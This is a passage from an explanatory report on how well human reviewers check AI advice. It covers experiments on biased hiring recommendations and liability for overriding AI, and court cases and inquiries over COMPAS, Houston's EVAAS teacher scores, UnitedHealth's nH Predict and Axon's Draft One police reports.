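Participants who picked three of the four good applicants had to take two from one group and one from the other, and the researchers measured how often the favoured group was white. Each participant first chose without AI, then worked on three more jobs with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice, in random order. Neutral advice recommended one applicant from each group. Severely biased advice recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers had three language models rank résumés and copied the rate at which the models preferred white applicants. Some participants got advice with the bias reversed.

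The results for the well-paid jobs were as follows:

| Advice | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white applicants | 0% | 9% |

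Without AI, participants showed almost no racial preference. When the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, and they followed severely biased advice only slightly less closely. For low-paid jobs, participants favoured white applicants 85% of the time when the AI recommended only white men and 14% of the time when it recommended only non-white men. The effects of severe bias were far too large to be due to chance, but some of the effects of moderate bias were not statistically significant. Finding no significant difference between the participants and the AI also does not prove that they matched exactly.

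Most participants were not professional recruiters. Wilson and colleagues found the participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and paid them the same whatever they chose. Many had a little experience of hiring or managing people, but those with more experience were not noticeably better at resisting the bias. The researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which the participant chose the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended, so the results describe the more attentive reviewers.

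A more important limit is that the four good applicants were equally qualified. Participants had to leave one out and had no strong reason to choose any particular one, so it was sensible to use the AI's recommendation to break the tie. The experiment therefore tested whether reviewers would stop a bias from affecting their choices, not whether they would notice that the AI had recommended someone incompetent. They also had little chance of noticing moderate bias, because each participant saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations, and a preference for white applicants in 74% of cases cannot be detected from a single case.

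The same is true of a recruiter who reviews one vacancy at a time. Someone has to look at many decisions together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this systemic oversight and distinguishes it from real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the AI's report on one patient. A law that requires a reviewer for every decision may provide plenty of real-time oversight without anyone counting how many women or Black applicants the software turns down.

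Participants' own accounts of the advice were a poor guide to how it affected them. Among those who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant, severe bias moved choices by only about 4 percentage points when it matched racial stereotypes, but by about 49 points when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resisted the bias that matched stereotypes because it was more obvious. This analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason to be careful when a recruiter says she saw the score and ignored it, since she may sincerely believe this and be wrong.

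The researchers also tested a possible remedy. Half the participants took an implicit-association test before choosing applicants, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures when, for example, white faces share a key with words for high status. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias "dropped 13%" when participants began with the test. The evidence in the paper is weaker. People who took the test first were about 13 points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant. Those participants may also have guessed from the test what the researchers were studying. An employer that bought such tests because of the 13% figure would be relying on a result that might not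 replicate.

### Professionals who knew that the AI could discriminate

For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had taken a test earlier. The "job applicants" had added up numbers for five minutes, and the "borrowers" had received money that they could return or keep. The professionals earned more if they chose somebody who had added well or returned a lot of the money.

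About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third had a "generic" AI and a third had a "fair" one. The generic AI used gender and nationality to predict performance and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The fair AI used neither characteristic. The researchers told AI users which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. In one example, a man received two plus signs for his gender and a woman two minus signs.

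The professionals did not follow the AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also turned choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

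These results are compatible because weak influence can do a lot of harm if it always favours the same group. Suppose the advice changes only 5 choices in 100, but each time in favour of a man. An employer making 10,000 such choices would give men 500 places that would otherwise have gone to women. A regulator who looked only at how often reviewers disagreed with the software would find them largely independent and might conclude that oversight was working.

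Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as averse to algorithms and say that they overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their data support this only in part. People who said they preferred men or Germans tended to choose them, but to the same extent whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

Financial incentives may partly explain the results. Following either AI in every case would have earned most participants more than their own judgment did, so the experiment paid them to accept discriminatory advice as long as it predicted well. Employers and banks often have the same incentive. The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of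 Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission recommends providing such guidance, monitoring results continuously, and giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

In both experiments, changing the advice helped more than having a person review it. Wilson's participants chose evenly when the advice was neutral, and the European professionals stopped favouring one gender when the AI stopped. That is a reason to test the software before anyone uses it, as Gillis and colleagues proposed, even if a person will make every final decision.

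### When people with AI do better

Reviewers sometimes improve on the software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 résumés. Recruiters could consult or skip this list, then search the database themselves and decide whom to contact. They did not see candidates' names, photos or gender.

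The researchers divided the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men who were selected. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this measure, and 0.8 means women were selected at 80% of the rate for men. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the AI's list and 0.85 for those who consulted it. When recruiters consulted the list, the ratio was 0.79 among the candidates they took from it and 0.88 among those they found in their own later searches.

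Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produce the fairest lists. The comparison with the AI alone is convincing, because recruiters clearly made its lists more balanced. The comparison with recruiters alone is much weaker, since the recruiters chose when to consult the list, often according to the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy. The software's own top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters consulted the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. So a difference of about 0.03 existed before any recruiter did anything, and the apparent benefit of using AI is only 0.04. (The paper gives it as 0.063, which is actually the figure for the later searches alone.)

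The ratio also measures gender balance, not the quality of the choices. It compares candidates with everyone in the database, including people with no relevant qualifications, so a vacancy for an electrician will tend to look unfair to women even if the recruiter contacts every qualified woman. Still, when recruiters searched without AI, the ratio was 0.69 for candidates whose entries they saw and 0.81 for those they decided to contact, which suggests that effort matters. If closer attention caused that improvement, an employer that uses AI to reduce the time spent on each vacancy could lose it.

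The best evidence on whether AI advice helps people make correct decisions comes from medicine, where a later test can show who was right. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it marked suspicious areas. In results published in 2025, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. They did 44% fewer readings and raised almost the same proportion of false alarms.

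The trial shows that trained specialists with a good tool can do better than specialists alone. It does not show how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes, because much of the benefit may have come from the software directing their attention to the right images. Radiologists also learn from biopsies whether a suspicious area was cancer, while a recruiter never gets comparable feedback about the people she rejects.

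If the software is better than the reviewer, overriding it may do harm. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same interviews with real applicants for technology jobs. The researchers checked the applicants' careers a year later, regardless of who had employed them, so they also had outcomes for people a recruiter would have rejected. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work and how senior the job was. Shortlisting by the AI's scores would also have raised the share of women by over 10 percentage points. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of an applicant's first answer influenced their scores for the rest.

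This does not prove that the AI recognised better workers, because most of America's 100 largest companies use the tool and some applicants may have found jobs because other employers had scored them with the same software. Avery and colleagues also compared recruiters with the AI rather than testing recruiters who could see its scores. But their results make it harder to assume that each override protects an applicant, since some overrides will replace a reasonable score with a tired recruiter's judgment.

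### Remedies that researchers have tested

Having reviewers decide before they see the advice can make them more independent. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people who had to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in pictured meals. Some participants made a choice first and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. All three designs add friction, a small obstacle to accepting advice without thinking.

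Participants in these groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw only a suggestion with an explanation, but they still accepted some of it, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding mental work. An employer that lets its recruiters choose their own software would therefore probably end up without these designs, and the recruiters who most need them would gain least. Green considers such designs promising but doubts that any can fully solve the problem. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong.

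It also matters whether the extra work falls on officials who override the algorithm or on those who follow it. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override, and Green lists these requirements among the measures that still need testing. They may prevent careless overrides, but they also give a busy official a reason to agree with the software, because agreeing requires neither. An agency worried about automation bias could instead require reasons for a random sample of decisions, whether or not the official followed the advice.

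Explanations have a mixed record. In one experiment that Green reviews, explanations unrelated to how a system worked made participants trust it more. Transparency could also make errors harder to find. Wilson and colleagues cite later research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, although the effect depended on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task.

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a plausible reason for the difference, after experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. People compare the effort of checking advice with the effort of doing the task themselves or accepting the answer. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier. A line drawn through a difficult maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

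Few explanations of scores work like that line. If a recruiter learns that an applicant scored 2 out of 5 because of "limited leadership experience", she still has to read the résumé to check whether this is true and then decide whether it matters for the job. Showing her a passage that the software misread would be more useful. Both AI groups in the European experiment received explanations, so it did not compare advice with and without them. But the explanations openly showed that a woman was losing marks for being a woman, and the professionals' choices still moved in that direction. They understood the advice well enough to object to it but apparently lacked a sufficient reason to do so.

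### Blame for disagreeing with an AI

Reviewers also have to think about what will happen to them if they are wrong. In Wei and colleagues' model, a doctor follows an AI partly because she expects a court to treat her more harshly for overriding correct advice than for following wrong advice. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested that expectation in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer.

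When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in her duty, compared with 73% when the AI had found it and she had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the AI's output alone increased her risk of losing a lawsuit. Agreeing with the AI gave her little protection compared with using no AI. When the case did not mention an AI, 56% blamed her for missing the bleed, and chance could explain the difference between 56% and 50%.

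One group of participants also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. In the brain bleed case, the share who blamed the radiologist for overriding the AI fell from 73% to 49%, but the effect was small in the cancer case. A doctor who can show how often a tool raises false alarms therefore has a better defence than one who can only say that she disagreed. The experiment is a rough guide to real trials, because each participant read a short description and decided alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

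Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed 10 physicians about an imaginary system that recommended drug doses. All ten worried that doctors would rely on it without thinking, especially when a hospital was busy. Yet most said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. The mock jurors' responses suggest that these physicians may be misjudging that risk, at least when the AI turns out to be right. Mansi and Riedl cite earlier research showing that doctors often change how they practise to reduce legal risks they do not accurately understand.

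Some of the physicians also worried about the record of their decisions. One imagined a lawyer asking why she had rejected a recommendation and how well she knew the guidelines behind it. "I'm a little concerned about how this data would be used," she said. Another said he felt safer prescribing a drug if he had documented a conversation with a specialist or a review of the specialist's notes. A third did not know how doctors should document a decision about an AI's recommendation. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these worries are. Most of the physicians were still in training, and none was using the system in question.

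The worry is reasonable, because lawsuits give a distorted view of a doctor's decisions. Suppose a radiologist overrides an AI 100 times in a year and is right 95 times. Those 95 patients have no reason to sue, and a jury will probably never hear about them. If one of the other five sues, his lawyer can show the jury a log that the software flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed the warning. Each override she records adds a little to her legal risk, even though most of them are right.

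She could reduce that risk by agreeing with the software more often, not consulting it, or recording as little as possible. All three would make the log less useful to a regulator who wants to know how much the AI influences her. A recorded first judgment could also be used against her. If she writes "no bleed" and changes her mind after seeing the AI's warning, the log shows that she missed the bleed at first. If she keeps to her view and is wrong, the log shows that she had a second chance to catch it. Jurors might give her credit for having looked at the scan herself, but she cannot count on it.

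Employers in Colorado have a reason to record how managers review AI advice, since evidence of an independent review can keep a decision outside the duties in the state's AI law. In medicine, a patient who sues can use the same kind of record as evidence, which gives doctors a reason not to keep one. A hospital could log everything automatically, but it cannot force doctors to write useful reasons, and those who fear a lawsuit may write a stock phrase such as "clinical judgment". Lawmakers could instead keep some of these records out of lawsuits so that hospitals can learn from them. That would probably produce more honest records, but an injured patient might lose the best evidence of what went wrong.

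### From the laboratory to daily work

Mistakes in AI advice are much easier to find in experiments than at work because they are more frequent. If a researcher makes a quarter of the advice wrong, a participant sees a mistake every four cases on average. If a hospital's tool is wrong 1% of the time and a doctor uses it 40 times a day, she sees a mistake about every two and a half days, after about a hundred correct recommendations. People who pass a short test of attention may not stay alert under those conditions. A 25-minute experiment like Wilson's cannot show whether reviewers become careless after a year or lose the skill they need to disagree with the advice.

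Reviewers at work may also do better than volunteers, because they know more about the cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault once caused the system to show some wrong scores, and the screeners were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. They had spoken to the callers and could look up a family's history, so they could check the score against independent information, whereas Wilson's participants had only a résumé and a recommendation.

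Feedback could change the results too. The European professionals complained in interviews that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. At Jobindex, recruiters who consulted the AI produced increasingly balanced lists over the 27 months, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters gradually learned its strengths and weaknesses. But they could see only how candidates responded and were rarely told whom the employer hired, so it is unclear what they could have learned about the quality of their choices.

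A volunteer in an experiment can usually reject the advice without consequences. An employee may have a quota, a manager who asks about every override, or no power to correct a system that keeps making the same mistake. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. Researchers could study these pressures by following employees' use of AI over months, but they need employers' permission. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on Wilson's study, says getting access to real hiring data is "almost impossible". The Danish study had such data because Kaya works for Jobindex.

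## Court cases and inquiries into advice that could not be contested

Courts can order an organisation to hand over records it would not show a researcher, and public-records laws can make a police department do the same. In four American cases, these powers or journalists revealed information about advice that the people affected could not contest. A defendant could not find out how a program had calculated his risk score, and teachers could not check the scores that threatened their jobs. Patients could not tell whether software or a doctor had ended their insurance cover, and readers of police reports could not tell which sentences an AI had written.

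### A secret score in a sentencing report

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with Loomis's COMPAS results attached. Three bars showed high scores for his risk of offending before trial, of offending again, and of violent reoffending.

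The same report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to take them into account. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk assessment, which he said suggested an "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

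Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information and that nobody could check the scores' accuracy while the developer, then called Northpointe, kept its method secret. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, rejected this argument for the state's Supreme Court. She pointed out that Loomis had seen the scores and that the report listed 21 questions and answers behind them, including one that recorded 12 past arrests. He could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that other facts made the scores misleading.

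Loomis could have corrected a wrong answer, such as the number of times police had arrested him, but neither he nor the judge could have worked out whether the correction lowered his score. Even the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not know how the program treated gender. Loomis said that it counted being male as a sign of risk, while the state said that it compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court approved the use of gender without settling which account was right, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate.

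Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without giving a reason.

The court's finding that the scores were not determinative rested mainly on a statement by the trial judge, who said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without them. Bradley wrote that the trial judge had essentially given the assessment "little or no weight". The trial judge may well have been right, since the crime and Loomis's record both supported a prison sentence. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned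 COMPAS. But a judge has an obvious reason to defend his own decision, and some participants in Wilson's hiring experiment who called the AI's advice unimportant had followed it anyway. The Wisconsin court accepted the judge's word about his reasoning, whereas the Amsterdam judges in the Uber case had wanted evidence.

### The warnings that Wisconsin judges now receive

The court did limit how judges could use COMPAS in later cases. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider a score when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. These uses are hard to separate, because a judge who decides that an offender cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually impose a prison sentence.

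Any background report that contains COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge about five problems:

- The developer has kept secret how the program weighs the facts.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
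- The developer designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Most of these warnings call for scepticism without indicating how much, so a judge who sees a score of 8 cannot work out whether the right figure is 7 or 4. The warning about groups is more useful. Bradley quotes the state's corrections department as saying that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent. A judge who knows this can check his record for violence.

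Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. In another separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack insisted that a judge may "consider" the scores but not "rely" on them. An appeal court could enforce that distinction only by reading the judge's stated reasons, and a careful judge can always write that she considered a score along with other factors.

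### Teachers who could not check their scores

From the 2011–12 to the 2015–16 school year, the Houston school district rated its teachers partly on how much their pupils' test results improved. A statistical program called EVAAS estimated how well each teacher's pupils should have done, given their earlier results, and attributed the difference to the teacher. The resulting "value-added" score made up a significant part of a teacher's evaluation, and the district could dismiss teachers with poor evaluations. Courthouse News reports that soon after introducing the system, the district set a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

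The developer, SAS Institute, treated the method as a trade secret. According to Education Week (2017), neither the teachers nor the district could see how the program calculated the scores or verify them. The district was therefore dismissing people based on scores it could not have defended in detail.

The teachers' union sued in 2014. In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Judge Stephen Smith described a tension between the understandable secrecy of commercial algorithms and the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes away something like a secure job. On the evidence before him, teachers had no meaningful way to check that the program had calculated their scores correctly, so he refused to dismiss the union's claim that the district's procedure was unfair.

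The district had admitted that mistakes could happen and that it would not promptly correct them, so even a teacher who managed to find one had no practical way to get it fixed. To change one teacher's score, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might have changed everyone else's scores too. If a clerk had assigned 25 strong pupils to the wrong class, for example, moving them would have raised one teacher's score, lowered another's and perhaps shifted the average with which the program compared the rest.

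Smith rejected the union's broader argument that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all. The constitution lets governments use crude methods that serve some rational purpose. He also did not order SAS to publish its method. If a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone.

The case never went to trial, so the ruling established only that the teachers had a claim worth trying. In October 2017 the district settled and agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could verify them. In a statement published by the American Federation of Teachers, the union said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. That was the winning side's prediction, but it is convincing,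 since a company that sells a secret formula has little reason to reveal it for one customer.

Loomis and the Houston teachers made similar complaints about secret methods, but the courts treated them differently, partly because the Houston scores were a formal part of each teacher's evaluation. The district could not plausibly claim that the scores made no difference. The Wisconsin trial judge could claim this about Loomis's COMPAS score, because no rule fixed how much it should count. A secret score is easier to challenge when the organisation using it has written down its weight, so a cautious organisation has a reason not to record it.

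### What UnitedHealth's patients allege

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022 and went to a nursing facility for rehabilitation. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying after about 19 days. His family thought he still needed care and paid for it themselves for nearly a year, until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit that, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, has become one of the most important in American health insurance. (Potter is a long-standing critic of the industry.)

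The suit concerns nH Predict, a program built by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how long the patient will need to stay. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment to end coverage for elderly patients. They say that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

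Patients like Lokken received a notice that their cover was ending, but the program's part in the decision became widely known only when the health news site STAT investigated it in 2023. Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's projections, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to an employee's average, an employee with one patient who stayed much longer than predicted would need others to leave earlier than predicted. Such a target would pressure employees to follow the program even if they had been instructed to use their own judgment.

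### The company's account of who decides

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of naviHealth employees. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals) work with patients and facilities, and can approve coverage but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish that a patient still needs the care refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all of them physicians. The company says that only these physicians deny coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, and that they do not rely on nH Predict.

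On this account, the program helps coordinators plan for a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging care at home. But the company also says that coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient should stay. The program could therefore influence denials through the timing of reviews, even if no physician ever sees its output. Suppose it predicts that a patient will be ready to leave after 16 days, and the coordinator schedules a review for day 15. If she had scheduled it for day 22, the patient might have had another week of paid care, even though the physician would have judged the case independently on either date.

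The court has not yet considered this possibility. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make the decisions. The remaining question is who actually made them. The same question arises under Colorado's law on automated decisions, but here it comes from UnitedHealth's promise to its customers.

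That makes the case narrower than the publicity suggests. The court will not decide whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation or whether the program's predictions were accurate. UnitedHealth could win even if the program often underestimated what patients needed, or lose even if its predictions were excellent, depending on whether its clinicians really made the decisions.

### What discovery has produced

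By February 2026 the company had given the plaintiffs more than 5,500 documents, amounting to nearly 55,000 pages. The plaintiffs wanted more, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March granted much of what they asked for. UnitedHealth had to hand over:

- documents on how the program works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
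- records of the company's internal AI Review Board concerning the program
- material on government investigations into its use for this kind of care
- projected savings on such care from the purchase of naviHealth
- performance reviews, pay and disciplinary records of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about it

The court let UnitedHealth withhold the program's data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs have probably lost little evidence about who decided. Source code could show how the program arrived at 16 days, but not whether a coordinator feared for her job if a patient stayed for 20, which her performance reviews might show. The code and data would matter far more if the plaintiffs had to prove that the predictions were wrong.

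The same order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it is not enough to show that the software was the cause, because UnitedHealthcare brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

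Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that UnitedHealth got an extra month to comply because of the volume and complexity of the records, which covered nearly a decade. The documents go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, so the public will learn what they contain only if the lawyers use them in open court filings or at a trial.

### Where the case stood in late 2026

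By autumn the two sides were arguing mostly about money and deadlines. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs say that one measure of their loss is the amount customers overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review by clinicians. They could calculate that amount without establishing, patient by patient, what a physician would have decided without nH Predict. They have not avoided that question entirely, because the class they want to represent consists of people who were denied benefits *due to* the program.

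UnitedHealth wanted to raise a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can protect a company from claims about prices it has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the defence came more than a year too late. According to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September, the magistrate judge allowed the defence, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the main allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, which it would have to do before the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other patients.

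Nearly three years after the suit began, no court had ruled on what part nH Predict played in denials. William Hull, one of the named plaintiffs, died in February 2026. A similar suit against Humana, another insurer that naviHealth served, is no further along. A *Scheduling Order* (2026) in that case gives the parties until April 2027 to argue over whether to certify a class.

### Police reports without a first draft

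Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, also sells Draft One, a program that writes police reports. It turns the audio from an officer's camera into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft. The officer fills in gaps, corrects mistakes, confirms that she has reviewed the text and copies it into her department's records.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used public-records requests to obtain police reports, emails, department policies and software settings from agencies that had bought Draft One. In *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025), the group reported that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the AI had written and which the officer had. Draft One did not keep the original draft once the officer had copied the text and closed the window.

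EFF quotes an Axon product manager as saying that the company did not store the draft "by design", because it wanted to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. Prosecutors generally have to give the defence evidence that could help the accused, which might include a draft that differs from the final report. However, the draft arguably adds little, since the officer is responsible for the final text and the recording still exists.

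A defence lawyer can use the recording to check what people said. If the report has a suspect admitting that he hit someone and the audio has him denying it, she can prove the mistake. But she cannot find out whether the AI or the officer introduced it, which affects how far a jury should trust the rest of the officer's account. The audio is less help with what nobody said aloud. If a report states that the suspect "appeared agitated", only the first draft can show whether the officer remembered this or accepted the AI's description.

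A department that lacks the drafts also cannot supervise how its own officers use the program. If the drafts were available, a police chief could compare 100 of them with the final reports to see how many the officers had changed. An officer who never changes anything may have had accurate drafts, but the chief would know whose reports to check against the recordings.

California's legislature responded with Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026. If an officer uses AI to write all or part of a report, the report must say so on every page, and the officer must sign it to confirm its contents. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on. The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's own statement, so a lawyer cannot treat it as though the officer had said it.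 This addresses part of the worry doctors had about recorded AI advice, but a lawyer can still use the draft to ask why the officer left a mistake in.

Keeping a page or two of text costs very little. The burden that Axon's manager mentioned comes from having to search for drafts, hand them over and answer questions about them, and it falls mainly on prosecutors and police. Disclosing drafts is also the purpose of the law, because a draft that nobody had to disclose would not help a defendant.

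### How each kind of hidden advice came to light

| Case | What people could not see | How it came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | How COMPAS weighed the facts | Litigation, after the scores appeared in his court file | Limits on use and written warnings |
| Houston teachers | How EVAAS calculated the scores | Litigation by teachers who had received their scores | The district gave up using unverifiable scores for dismissals |
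| nH Predict | Whether software or a clinician ended their cover | Journalism, followed by litigation | Documents for the plaintiffs, but no ruling on the tool's role |
| Draft One | Which words the AI had written | Public-records requests | California police must keep first drafts |

Litigation is the most powerful of these methods because a judge can compel a company to hand over internal records that it would not give a reporter. But it depends on someone knowing enough to sue. Loomis and the teachers had their scores and lacked only the method used to calculate them. UnitedHealth's patients knew that their coverage had ended, but were much less likely to know about the software before journalists reported on it.

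Journalists can expose a system that nobody affected has heard of, but they depend on employees who are willing to talk or share documents. Public-records requests don't require a leak or an injured plaintiff. However, they generally reach only public bodies and can produce only records that exist. EFF, for example, could show that the drafts were missing but not what they contained.

### Why the cases cannot show how common the problem is

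According to Potter, the "90% error rate" claimed for nH Predict is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. If patients appealed 0.2% of 10,000 denials and won 90% of those appeals, they appealed 20 and won 18. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, so even if every appeal was decided correctly, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% may be much too high for denials in general. But many people who have just left hospital are too ill to appeal, and some will not know they can. A reversal also does not always mean the first decision was unreasonable, because a patient may send in new medical records with the appeal. Independent doctors could get a far better estimate, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, by reviewing a random sample of 400 denials that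 nobody appealed.

Figures for the whole market are somewhat more informative. Potter cites data showing that private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, and that patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. About one denial in ten was therefore reversed. But these figures cover decisions made with and without AI, so they do not show whether software made wrongful denials more or less common.

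Court cases are an even more selective sample than appeals. To sue, someone has to find out that a system exists, suspect that it harmed them, find a lawyer, and bring a claim that the law recognises. Suppose one system scores 1,000 people, all of whom know about it, and 1% sue. A second system scores 100,000 people, none of whom know about it. The first will lead to 10 lawsuits and the second to none, even if the second system's scores are much worse. Lawsuits can also make a tool that works well for almost everyone look bad, because nobody sues over a score that helped them.

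These four cases involve a criminal court, a school district, a Medicare insurer and the police, probably because all of them have legal duties to give people notices, reasons or records that can help someone begin a challenge. A private employer often has no such duty to an applicant it rejects. If Eightfold scored applicants without their knowledge, as the suit against it alleges, the lack of earlier lawsuits is not evidence that the scores were accurate or fair.

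## Field studies of compliance and enforcement

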